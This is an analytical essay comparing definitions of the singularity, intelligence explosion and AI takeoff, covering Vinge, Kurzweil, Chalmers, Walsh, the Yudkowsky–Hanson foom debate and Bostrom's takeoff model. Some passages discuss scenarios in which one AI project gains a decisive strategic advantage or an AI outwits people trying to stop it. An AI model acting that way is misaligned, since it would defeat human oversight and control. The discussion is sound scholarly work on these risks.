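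Vinge's later statements favor defining the singularity by superhuman intelligence. In 1998 he described very rapid progress as a plausible side effect of superintelligence. In a talk to a conference on accelerating change, Vinge (2005) asked how long "the transition through the Singularity" would take. In a hard takeoff, it takes a very short time, perhaps less than 100 hours, and comes without obvious warning signs. In a soft takeoff, it takes years, and people may disagree about exactly when it began and ended. Vinge counted both as transitions through the Singularity, so his definition does not require a jump in capability. He hoped for a soft takeoff because he thought a hard one would be more like a natural disaster than a social change.

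In the same talk he explained why he had kept the word. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function loses some regular property, and the function doesn't have to become infinite there. For example, $|x|$ falls steadily to zero and then rises steadily, with no gaps or infinite values, but its slope switches from $-1$ to $1$ at $x = 0$. If technological progress followed a curve with a kink like this, its pace would change but its level would not jump.

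Technology could also transform the world without a Singularity in Vinge's sense. He imagined a future in which computer hardware becomes extremely powerful, nobody ever learns to write software complex enough to use it fully, and progress levels off into a golden age. He would not call this a Singularity, however much life changed, because no superhuman mind appears, though von Neumann's remark might well apply to it.

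### Can anyone predict what comes afterward?

Vinge's strongest statements about prediction amount to an argument with four premises:

1. Technology will produce minds much greater than human minds.
2. Those minds will then drive events.
3. To predict what a mind will do, one must be able to follow its thinking.
4. People cannot follow the thinking of much greater minds.

It would follow that people cannot predict events after such minds arrive. In 1998 Hanson organized a debate on these claims. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 had responded by mid-August (Hanson 1998, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*). Vinge replied to them, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians mailing list from September 6 to 20 (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*).

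Few of the commentators disputed that superhuman minds are possible, but several disputed that such minds would drive events. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, pointed out that Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that very intelligent beings may not want to run other people's lives. People and bacteria could both be said to dominate the Earth, because they mostly compete for different things. The philosopher Max More argued that a superintelligence would still need money, cooperation and physical equipment, and that the economy would absorb its ideas at the pace of slower organizations. He expected its effects on the world to be continuous even if it appeared suddenly. If More is right, capability can jump without any break in human affairs.

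The premise about following another mind's thinking is the weakest. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, took up the comparison of people to insects. A butterfly doesn't know what a human is, but it avoids large animals, and that includes people. Lice and cockroaches have long thrived around people. Their models of the world leave out nearly everything about us but still predict the few things that matter to them.

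A spectator cannot predict the moves of a chess program that plays far better than any human, since anyone who could would play as well as the program. But the spectator can predict who will win. Ignoring draws, a lead of 400 Elo points gives the program about a 91 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 800 points about 99 percent. The outcome becomes easier to predict as the gap in skill grows, even though the moves become harder to predict, because the spectator knows that the program is designed to win. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument about superintelligence: its makers can influence its values, and a mind with great power over the world will tend to make the world fit its values. Someone who knew those values could therefore predict a good deal without following the mind's reasoning. Someone who did not know them could predict much less, and most of the uncertainty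 seems to come from not knowing them.

Other constraints hold regardless of what a mind wants. Nielsen gave the example of the speed of light, which a signal is unlikely to exceed however intelligent its sender. He also objected to treating prediction as all or nothing. Nobody could be certain who would win the 1996 American presidential election, but the polls showed that a Clinton victory was very likely. A forecast of events after the Singularity could be much less reliable than that and still be useful.

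Hanson disputed the premise that people cannot follow greater minds. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all. People can, and they have general theories of language, logic and computation that apply to minds unlike their own. Groups of people also manage systems that no single person understands. Vinge admitted that he had no decisive reply, though he still intuitively disagreed. Hanson's argument shows that the goldfish comparison assumes what it should prove, namely that minds can be ranked on a single scale and that those at each level cannot understand those above. But people might still be unable to keep up in practice, for example if an explanation took a thousand years to read.

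Bostrom's other objection was that if nothing can be known about the world after the Singularity, nobody has a reason to steer toward a good outcome, since nobody can tell which present actions would help. Vinge never accepted that conclusion. In 1993 he wrote that people are free to set the initial conditions, and his later preference for a soft takeoff makes sense only if people can foresee some of the consequences.

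By the start of the open discussion, Vinge had retreated to the milder claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", which is credible but a matter of degree. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though he noted that Vinge still liked to use the word. Hanson concluded that Vinge meant only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that his opinions about how soon and how fast were not part of the concept. But Vinge (2007) returned to the stronger wording in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, calling later events "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm".

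Bostrom had asked how to describe a future in which superintelligence arrives and progress is extremely fast, but the results are predictable. We could say that there was no singularity, or that there was one and Vinge had misdescribed it. Vinge's later definitions suggest the second answer. In 2007 he defined the Singularity as the creation of beings, or people's becoming beings, "who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension", and made the point about flatworms in a separate sentence. Vinge (2010) used the same definition and stood by his earlier statement that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

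### A horizon that moves

Some people define the singularity by the limit of foresight. Templeton, in a comment under *Better word than "singularity"*, described Vinge's idea as a discontinuity "(of sorts) of comprehension". This definition depends on whose comprehension is meant. Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, argued in 1998 that the singularity is a horizon people never reach, because it recedes as their intelligence grows and they see further. He added that, to somebody living without modern technology, the people arguing about the singularity on the internet were already past it.

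Suppose people can foresee 20 years' worth of technological progress at today's pace. If progress becomes ten times as fast, they can see two calendar years ahead. If it becomes a thousand times as fast, they can see about a week ahead. The horizon gets steadily closer, but there is no particular day when foresight fails unless the pace becomes infinite. If people also get better at forecasting, perhaps with the help of the same machines, the horizon moves further away again.

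Vinge agreed that somebody who became superhuman would see a horizon rather than a singularity. He kept the word "singularity" for two reasons. He expected the change to be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, much larger than anything people have adapted to. He also doubted that the same "us" would be there to look back. A child develops continuously from a four-cell embryo, but it would be odd to say that the embryo had merely extended its horizon.

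The development of an embryo is a good example of radical change without a jump, but it does not make the prediction horizon a specific event. Defining such an event requires specifying an observer and a standard, for instance by asking when a well-informed person with the unaided brain of 1993 could no longer forecast technology one year ahead. That point could be reached gradually, and two careful people could easily date it several years apart.

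### Kurzweil's smooth curves

Kurzweil restated his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, in a 2006 article in *The Futurist*, describing the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such wide effects, that "human existence on this planet will be irreversibly altered". He expected people to merge their minds with computers along the way. Answering questions about the book, he treated even tiny robots in the brain and greatly enhanced intelligence as a precursor. He said the Singularity itself would come when machine intelligence redesigns itself in ever faster cycles and progress becomes too fast for unenhanced human minds.

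His curves are smooth because they combine many technologies. Each one follows an S-shape, with a slow start, a burst of rapid improvement and then a plateau. When one technology nears its plateau, the pressure to replace it grows, and its successor takes over. In computing, transistors succeeded vacuum tubes, and integrated circuits succeeded separate transistors. A plot of computing power per dollar would show a steady rise through every change of method, even though a plot of vacuum tubes alone would show progress ending.

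Kurzweil argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that people underestimate where exponential growth leads because a short piece of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. After a month it has reached 1.059, while a straight line drawn at the starting slope gives 1.058, a difference too small to notice. After ten years the quantity is 1,024 and the straight line gives about 8. Someone relying on the line would be astonished and might well call the result a sudden break, even though the quantity grew without a jump.

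A smooth curve does not mark where the period starts, so Kurzweil based his date on a level of capability. He chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. But *celebrating*, an anniversary page on his website, says that his 2005 book described the transition as already in its early stages. The Singularity can therefore be under way for forty years before 2045. In the 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil keeps the 2045 date but uses the word to mean the merger with AI itself, in which people connect their brains to computers and multiply their mental power millions of times. This meaning is closer to Vinge's idea of reaching superhumanity through intelligence amplification.

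Critics object that exponential growth does not last. The physicist Theodore Modis thinks the whole series of technologies will follow an S-curve of its own. Such a curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential until it reaches about 1 percent of its ceiling, and after that it can rise only another hundredfold. This would seriously weaken the forecast for 2045, but the definition could still apply, because a hundredfold improvement in technology might change human life irreversibly.

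The definition is much less demanding than the forecast. It requires only rapid technological change and a permanent transformation of life, without specifying how rapid or how deep. The clause about unenhanced minds helps by specifying who would experience the break, but it also means that people who accept the enhancements might not experience one.

### Eden's three-part formula

After studying the debate for nearly a decade, Eden concluded that every careful account of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. The word "discontinuity" makes this definition seem to require a jump.

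Eden uses "discontinuity" to mean a turning point in human history, as in von Neumann's remark, so his definition does not require a sudden jump in capability. He says the turning point may last a few hours, as in a hard takeoff, or decades, like the "waves" into which the futurist Alvin Toffler divided history. Machine capability could follow its old trend throughout a turning point that takes thirty years. Such a turning point would be a discontinuity only in the sense that life before and life after differ greatly.

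Eden comes close to describing a jump in capability in one passage, where he suggests that a graph of average intelligence, measured in IQ points, might show a "radical discontinuity" if superintelligence emerges. But the IQ scale itself would cause that discontinuity. An IQ score measures how rare a level of performance is among people, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the best performer among eight billion people would score about 195. Above that level there is nobody to compare a machine with, so the score loses its meaning even if the machine improves in tiny, regular steps. Eden similarly says that superintelligence is the level at which the traditional measures stop working.

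Vinge's main image for the discontinuity is the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary beyond which outsiders can see nothing. The physics suits a gradual reading better than he may have intended. According to general relativity, an astronaut who falls into a very large black hole notices nothing special while crossing the horizon. The breakdown comes later, at the singularity in the center. To explain Vinge's metaphor, the Long Now Foundation quotes Stephen Hawking's statement that at the singularity "our ability to predict the future would break down". People who use the horizon and the singularity interchangeably are confusing a boundary that one can drift across with a place where the laws of physics fail.

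The other two parts of the formula are ambiguous. "Acceleration" may refer to intelligence, computing power per dollar, economic output or several other quantities, so two accounts can satisfy the formula while describing unrelated things. "Superintelligence" may mean machines or enhanced people. Eden himself complains that "singularity" therefore stands for both one of the greatest threats to human existence and humanity's most magnificent achievement. The remark he treats as canonical doesn't satisfy the formula, because Ulam's report of it doesn't mention superintelligence.

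The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but, on Eden's account, rejects discontinuity. Chaisson measures complexity by the energy that flows through a system each second per unit of mass. The figure for the Sun is about 0.0002 watts per kilogram. A resting 70-kilogram person uses about 100 watts, or 1.4 watts per kilogram, which is roughly 7,000 times as much. Chaisson finds that this quantity has risen faster and faster from galaxies through living things to technology. Superintelligence would be the next step in the series, and he sees no reason to think it "any more important than the past emergence of increasingly intricate complex systems".

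This counterargument to singularity hypotheses is less powerful than Eden claims, because Chaisson is judging importance on a cosmic scale. The asteroid that wiped out most of the dinosaurs was a minor event in the history of the galaxy, but a decisive one for the dinosaurs. Vinge could accept Chaisson's whole series, since he compared the Singularity to the rise of human life on Earth and never said that it was without precedent. The two sides can agree on every curve and date and still disagree about whether a step that transforms human life deserves a special name when there have been many such steps in the history of the universe.

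### Claims that the singularity has begun

Altman opens his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* by declaring that humanity is "past the event horizon". The image follows Vinge's black hole, but Altman's forecasts show that he does not think foresight has failed. He forecasts AI systems with novel insights in 2026 and capable robots in 2027, and he expects people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. The essay also does not meet Vinge's condition of superhuman minds, since Altman describes humanity as only close to building superintelligence. It fits Kurzweil's definition instead, a period of rapid change along a smooth curve, which allows one to be inside the Singularity long before its most dramatic effects.

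Altman's statements in 2026 are harder to fit to a single definition. In July he described the world as already in the singularity, and in December as on the eve of it. The December statement implies an event still to come, such as the arrival of Vinge's superhuman minds. The July statement makes more sense if the singularity is a period that has already started. Altman may have been speaking loosely, but taken literally, the two statements use different definitions.

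Clark's claim in October that the singularity had begun relies on the idea that AI speeds up science and technology until people struggle to keep up. This is close to von Neumann's remark, with AI added as the cause, and to Kurzweil's point about unenhanced minds. The claim can be true without any machine surpassing people at everything, so Marcus's objection that current AI falls short of general intelligence does not refute it. But it has the same problem of the moving horizon. Specialists in many fields could not keep up with their own literature long before language models, so Clark needs to specify how much further behind they have to fall.

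Stripe's founders dated the singularity to January 1, 2026. The surge in new companies on Stripe might be an early sign of a transformed economy, but on its own it meets none of the definitions above. It does not involve superhuman minds or a future that people cannot foresee, and one year of rapid growth does not show that life has changed irreversibly.

The strength of the claim that the Singularity "has begun" depends on the definition used. Under Kurzweil's definition, it is a modest claim that his readers could already have made in 2005. Under Vinge's 2007 wording, it is a very strong one, because a machine has to surpass people in *every* intellectual and creative dimension. A system that outdid every mathematician but lacked ordinary common sense would not qualify. If machines gain these abilities one at a time, the Singularity in Vinge's sense occurs only when they gain the last one,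 and much of the upheaval that people associate with it could be over by then.

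## Intelligence explosion and takeoff: from human-level AI to superintelligence

Another group of definitions is about machine intelligence. The oldest is in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good inferred that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to stay under control.

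This inference skips a step, which Chalmers (2010) supplies in *The Singularity*. He argues that a machine more intelligent than people can design a better machine than people can, so if people designed the first machine, it can design one better than itself. This works only if the machine is better than the whole team that built it, but Good's definition compares it with one person at a time. A machine that outthinks each engineer individually might still get less done than the thousands of engineers who built it. Its owners could run thousands of copies, but only if they had enough computers.

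Good's definition doesn't require the explosion to happen at any particular speed, but he predicted a near-jump in an earlier lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so there would be only a very short transition from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He recommended simulating intelligence on ordinary computers to lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt. The forecast has not held up well, since chess programs, machine translation and language models all became useful well before any machine could far surpass people at everything.

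### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, it means that ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, it means that speed and intelligence become infinite. He uses the term to mean an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one, whether or not either becomes infinite.

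His argument uses three levels of intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by behavior, so the argument does not depend on whether machines are conscious. It has three premises:

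1. People will create AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

It follows that AI++ will arrive before too long, absent defeaters. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a shortage of resources, a lack of interest, or deliberate prevention. Chalmers does not count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion close to trivial. For example, if machines could not design better machines, the argument would be wrong.

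Chalmers supports the first premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behavior. He also argues that if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, people should be able to do it much faster. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

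The second premise depends on how people create AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning and artificial evolution are much better candidates. Chalmers expects that people will either create AI by an extendible method or create AI that helps them find one.

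The third premise is Good's inference, which Chalmers turns into an argument by mathematical induction. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let $\delta$ be the difference in intelligence between them. If each system can create another that exceeds it by at least $\delta$, there will be an AI₂, an AI₃ and so on, until the differences add up to superintelligence. To rule out ever smaller steps, $\delta$ can be a ratio and AI++ a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred. With a ratio of 1.1, the number of generations needed is

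$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 1.1} \approx 48.3,$$

so the 49th generation gets there. If each generation takes a year, the climb from human level takes 49 years, which is still "within decades". Machine intelligence would double about every seven years, much more slowly than Moore's law. This gradual ascent, with no jump anywhere in it, meets Chalmers's definition in full. He himself thought that "within years" would be a reasonable estimate for these steps, but he chose the longer limit to keep the claim conservative.

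The limit does exclude some slow paths. Hanson objects that Chalmers's conclusion is too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce the same result. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers that average IQ scores have risen by about three points per decade, a rate that would add only 90 points in 300 years. That might take people to the level of AI+, but the gain would be far smaller than the gap between a mouse and a human. His definition therefore requires fast progress by historical standards.

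He considers a lack of motivation the most likely defeater. People may decide not to build AI+, or AI+ systems may decide that creating successors is against their interests. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. If governments banned the research for a thousand years, there would be no singularity, but the argument would be unaffected.

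### Does each generation improve the next in proportion?

Chalmers calls the crucial assumption behind the third premise the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose instead that a 10 percent gain leads to a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Even compounded over endless generations, these gains would raise intelligence by only about 21 percent in total.

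Diminishing returns can defeat the argument without imposing a ceiling on intelligence. If intelligence grows by 10 percent in the first generation, 10/2 percent in the second, 10/3 percent in the third, and so on, it grows without limit. But it takes more than $10^{19}$ generations to grow a hundredfold, which is too slow to meet Chalmers's deadline at any plausible generation time.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the argument is unsound because a series of shrinking gains approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that the argument defines each new generation as exceeding its creator by at least $\delta$, so McDermott has to deny that there will always be such a generation. This reply is logically correct, but the definition doesn't show that each generation can build such a successor.

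In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh defines the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself to become more intelligent, and its intelligence starts growing exponentially until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. He predicts superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and objects only to the runaway growth. His definition is stricter than Chalmers's, whose induction also works if every generation adds the same fixed amount of intelligence, so steady linear progress could produce a singularity under Chalmers's definition but not Walsh's.

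Walsh argues for diminishing returns by pointing out that AI systems have often improved quickly at first and then stalled. Chalmers argues for the opposite view on the grounds that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in results. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Neither observation is strong evidence. A stall may only show that one method is exhausted, and researchers have often moved on to another. The Turing example compares two designers at one moment, both able to draw on all earlier mathematics, whereas the thesis is about whether the advantage carries over from one generation to the next. Chalmers was disappointed that none of the 26 replies to his article examined the thesis closely, since he thought the prospects for a singularity might largely depend on it.

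An audience member at Berkeley suggested a parody of Good's argument. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who teaches better than every existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Almost nobody would accept this conclusion. The likely flaw is that a teacher who is 10 percent better does not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, partly because the pupils' brains have limits. A defender of Good's argument can reply that machines have no such fixed brain, but would then be conceding that the form of the argument proves nothing unless, in the case at hand, a more capable designer produces a proportionally more capable successor.

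Walsh argues that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it, and he considers this one of his strongest objections. He wrote that better speech recognition had not improved deep learning, the method behind it. This was fair in 2016, but AI has since contributed to its own development, as Ord's examples of matrix multiplication and coding show. Walsh directs the objection at a passage in which Chalmers says that *people* will soon be able to improve the learning algorithm, so it doesn't rebut that passage. It applies better to the third premise, in which machines make the improvements.

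Chalmers partly anticipates this objection by restating the argument without assuming that intelligence is a single quantity. He needs a capacity, $G$, that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it can create systems with still more. Programming ability is a plausible example. He also needs $G$ to be correlated with some other capacity, $H$, that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. The correlation can be loose, as long as a large enough increase in $G$ produces a given increase in $H$. In this version, an explosion in programming ability might greatly improve science while doing nothing for wisdom or happiness, and which capacities it would improve is an empirical question.

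Two of Walsh's other objections are weaker. He adapts Vinge's point about fast-thinking dogs to argue that speed alone does not create intelligence. Chalmers agrees, and does not count pure gains in speed as gains in intelligence. Walsh also sees no reason why human intelligence should be a tipping point, and asks whether that would mean the intelligence of an average person or of the smartest person ever. Chalmers's levels specify which human is meant, and he accepts that self-improvement could in principle begin below the human level. But Walsh is right that people may not be intelligent enough to start the process.

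Computational complexity is a more serious obstacle. For some problems, the work required grows faster than even exponentially growing computing power. A search through every possible ordering of 100 items takes $100!$ steps, and adding a single item multiplies the work by 101. If computing power doubles every year, it takes nearly seven years to go from 100 items to 101. Walsh admits that much of AI consists of shortcuts that avoid exhaustive search, though these have limits too. People have achieved a good deal despite the same limits, so a machine could be far more capable than any human without solving such problems perfectly. But designing better AI might itself become harder in this way, which would undermine the proportionality thesis. Paul Allen, a cofounder of Microsoft, described a related "complexity brake", in which scientists need more specialized knowledge the deeper they go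 into a natural system.

There may also be an upper limit to intelligence. Chalmers would be surprised if evolution had happened to stop near it. Walsh replies that there is little reason to think the limit is far above us either. How far above us it seems depends partly on how intelligence is measured. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Hutter (2012) uses a measure from 0 to 1 that averages how well an agent achieves its goals across all possible environments, giving simpler ones more weight. If a person scored 0.2, no machine could score more than five times as high. Superintelligence defined as a hundred times human intelligence would then be impossible, even if the best possible machine were as far above us as we are above mice.

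### Yudkowsky's "foom" and Hanson's reply

Chalmers leaves open how many projects take part in the explosion, whereas in Yudkowsky's "foom" a single system outruns the rest of the world. Hanson considers that unlikely. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* explains that he thinks of AI as an input to the economy, like electricity, which no single inventor introduces at one moment. But he does not doubt that takeoff could be fast, and the collected essays from the debate by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues include his *Emulations Go Foom*.

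There are two disputes, one about speed and one about whether a single project gets far ahead of all the others. Suppose one project has 1 percent of the world's AI capability and other projects have the rest. If every project doubles its capability each month, total capability grows about 4,000-fold in a year, but the first project still has 1 percent, so growth is very fast without a foom. If instead the first project doubles its capability every month and the others double theirs every year, it overtakes all of them combined in a little over seven months.

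A project can also overtake the others gradually. If it doubles every year and the others double every twelve years, it overtakes them in a little over seven years. This would be a local takeoff, in which one project leaves the others behind, but few people would call it a foom because the world would have years to respond. The leading project's capability doesn't jump in any of these examples. Every project grows exponentially, and the leader overtakes the others because it grows faster.

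A project's chance of pulling far ahead therefore depends mainly on whether it can keep its improvements to itself. If rivals can copy its methods within a month or two, they will soon grow about as fast, and Hanson is right. If the improvements depend on the system's own abilities, and rivals cannot copy the system, a small difference in growth rates can build up into an overwhelming lead. Self-improvement alone doesn't guarantee such a lead, because a whole economy of AI projects could also improve itself by trading ideas and tools.

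### Bostrom's definition of takeoff

In *The kinetics of an intelligence explosion*, a chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) defines the start and end of a takeoff. It starts when a machine reaches the human baseline, the general intellectual ability of a representative adult who can use the information sources and technology available in developed countries. It ends when a machine reaches strong superintelligence, a level vastly greater than the combined intellectual ability of contemporary humanity. Bostrom bases both thresholds on human ability in about 2014, so they stay the same even if people later become more capable.

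Bostrom says that between these points the system may pass a "crossover", after which its own work contributes more to its improvement than everyone else's. His definition does not require this shift to recursive self-improvement, so a takeoff driven throughout by human engineers would still count.

He sorts takeoffs by how long they last:

| Takeoff | Duration | What people can do during it |
|---|---|---|
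| Slow | Decades or centuries | Train experts, negotiate treaties and test different approaches |
| Moderate | Months or years | Apply existing institutions and systems, with little time to build new ones |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nothing they have not prepared in advance |

The boundaries are loose. A takeoff lasting weeks falls between the fast and moderate categories here, but the next chapter of the book counts it as fast, and describes a slow takeoff as lasting "many years or decades". A fifteen-year takeoff could therefore be moderate in one chapter and slow in the next. This hardly matters for Bostrom's purpose, which is to ask what people would have time to do, but it matters for judging whether a forecast was right.

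To analyze the speed, Bostrom writes the rate at which a system's intelligence $I$ increases as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}.$$

Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The formula cannot be used to make predictions until someone specifies how to measure these quantities. It is useful mainly because it separates two reasons a takeoff could be fast. Developers may put in much more effort, or improvements may become much easier to find.

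Bostrom gives a numerical example in which people supply a constant amount of effort, $c$, and the system doubles in capability every 18 months. For constant effort to produce this exponential growth, recalcitrance has to fall in proportion as the system improves, so he sets it to $1/I$. At the crossover, the system starts to contribute effort equal to its own intelligence. The equation changes from $dI/dt = cI$ to

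$$\frac{dI}{dt} = (c + I)\,I.$$

The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and the ones after that take about 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months. The system becomes a thousand times as capable in just under 18 months, which would have taken about 15 years at the old pace. The equation gives infinite capability at 18 months, but Bostrom expects physical limits to take effect by then.

If a thousandfold improvement is enough to reach strong superintelligence, this part of the takeoff falls in the moderate band. The same curve with hours in place of months describes a fast takeoff. In both cases the system passes through every intermediate level, so continuous testing would show no gap. Someone who tested it only at the crossover and 18 months later, however, would find it more than 13 years ahead of the old trend. The pace changes abruptly at the crossover, but only because the example ignores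 the system's own contribution before then. A takeoff can therefore be fast in Bostrom's sense and still be continuous.

Bostrom also describes cases in which steady progress looks like a jump. Suppose an AI's specialized part scores 50 on a test, its general reasoning part scores 10, and the system always uses the better answer. If the general part improves by 10 points a month, the system's score stays at 50 for four months and then climbs by 10 points a month. Bostrom takes a second example from Yudkowsky, which is that people may exaggerate the distance between a "village idiot" and Einstein. If a machine has to gain 50 units to get from a mouse to a dull human and only one more to match Einstein, and it gains one unit a month, it will look stupid for four years and then cross the whole human range in a month.

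Bostrom describes one real jump. If human-level AI depends on a single missing insight, the breakthrough might take a machine from below human level to far above it without stopping at the levels in between. This is the single-idea argument again, and AI Impacts' reply to it applies here too. Bostrom also expects rapid progress because a machine might reach human-level reading ability and then absorb the whole Library of Congress within weeks. In *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of the chapter, a participant asks why such a machine would not already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Language models have borne this objection out, because their developers train them on enormous amounts of text from the start, which leaves no unread library for them to absorb once they reach human level.

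Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, but he does not rule out a slow one. His main remaining reason is that the effort going into AI will increase, first because people see its promise and then because the AI does more of the work. A good objection to the second part, found in the same discussion, is that growth in effort is very different from one system contributing more to its own improvement than the entire outside world does. Bostrom does not estimate how capable a system would have to be to do that.

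The length of a takeoff also affects the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Bostrom looked at six technologies that mattered to the superpowers, including the atomic bomb and the satellite, and found that the leader was about 1 to 60 months ahead of its nearest rival. If a takeoff lasts only a few days, a project with even a one-month lead will finish before the next one starts. In a slow takeoff, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

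A moderate takeoff may or may not give one project a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose it takes nine months to get from the human baseline to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and one project is six months ahead. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom thinks this lead could be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, although neither project's capability has jumped. Copying would narrow the gap, but a rival that falls too far behind may be unable to use what it copies.

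### When there is no single human level

Most of these definitions assume that a machine reaches human level at a particular moment. Baumann thinks this unlikely, because AI will probably surpass people in some fields long before others. The following scores for an imaginary AI system, with an ordinary adult at 100, show how the definitions apply if he is right. The first two abilities double every year, and the third every three years.

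| | Year 0 | Year 3 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing AI | 100 | 800 | 6,400 |
| Mathematics | 200 | 1,600 | 12,800 |
| Practical judgment | 25 | 50 | 100 |

Suppose that a score of 6,400 counts as superintelligence. If only the ability to design AI matters, the takeoff starts in year 0 and lasts six years. If every ability must reach each level, it starts in year 6 and lasts 18 years, until practical judgment reaches 6,400. If every ability must reach human level for the takeoff to start, but only AI design and mathematics must reach 6,400 for it to end, the takeoff seems to happen all at once in year 6. This apparent jump comes entirely from using different standards for the start and the end.

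Good's definition is the most demanding here, since an ultraintelligent machine must far surpass people at *all* intellectual activities. But under his mechanism, a machine that is excellent at designing machines could start an explosion despite having poor practical judgment, so the explosion might be well under way before any machine meets his definition. Chalmers's version with separate capacities handles this case best, because it requires the ability to design AI to keep amplifying itself but allows other abilities to lag behind. Bostrom's definition needs an additional rule for combining unequal abilities into one level.

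A system might become very powerful without general intelligence. A participant in the discussion of Bostrom's chapter imagines an AI that is extremely good at financial trading or warfare and can outwit anyone who tries to stop it. Such a system would not be superintelligent under any of the definitions in this group.

### When everything speeds up together

Hutter asks what an intelligence explosion would look like to the people in it and to those watching. He considers a virtual society of intelligent programs running on computers that keep getting faster. If the programs and their virtual surroundings speed up equally, the inhabitants would notice no change in their own lives, but if they could see the outside world, it would appear to slow down. At a thousand times the original speed, one day outside would last a thousand days for them.

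At first, people outside would see the programs thinking faster. They could record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would keep falling further behind. Hutter argues that they might eventually be unable to distinguish the activity from noise, since perfectly compressed information looks random to anyone who cannot decode it. He asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group experiences one.

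Chalmers excludes pure increases in speed from his definition of an intelligence explosion, so the uniform case is only a speed explosion. But Bostrom counts a sufficiently fast mind as a form of superintelligence, and he measures progress by an outside clock and against a fixed human standard. Under his definition, this society could go through a takeoff without its members noticing. If the entire universe sped up, including every clock, no observation could reveal the change, and it is unclear what it would mean to say that anything had sped up.

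Chalmers replies that a real speed-up would probably be uneven. Some processes would stay at their old speed, giving the inhabitants a point of comparison, and better algorithms would make a qualitative difference to how they thought. He also admits that speed and intelligence are hard to separate. A being that did in one second what the Manhattan Project's scientists did in years would seem vastly more intelligent than us, even if it only thought human thoughts about a hundred million times faster. The best response to Hutter's puzzle is to state whose clock a definition uses. Whether anyone feels the explosion is a separate question, since it could happen unnoticed.

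### What a jump would and would not satisfy

If human researchers found the missing insight in Bostrom's example and their next system went from below human level to superintelligence, the jump in capability would be as large as any described in the debate. It would not meet every definition of an intelligence explosion, however, because people would have done all the design work.

| Definition | Would this jump satisfy it? | Can it hold without a jump? |
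|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Yes, if the system far surpasses people at everything | Yes, because it is a level that machines can reach gradually |
| Chalmers's singularity | No, unless machines then design more intelligent successors | Yes, with small improvements over decades |
| Walsh's singularity | No, unless the system then improves itself exponentially | Yes, because exponential growth can be smooth |
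| Yudkowsky's foom | Only if the system outruns the rest of the world | Yes, if one project's growth is steep enough |
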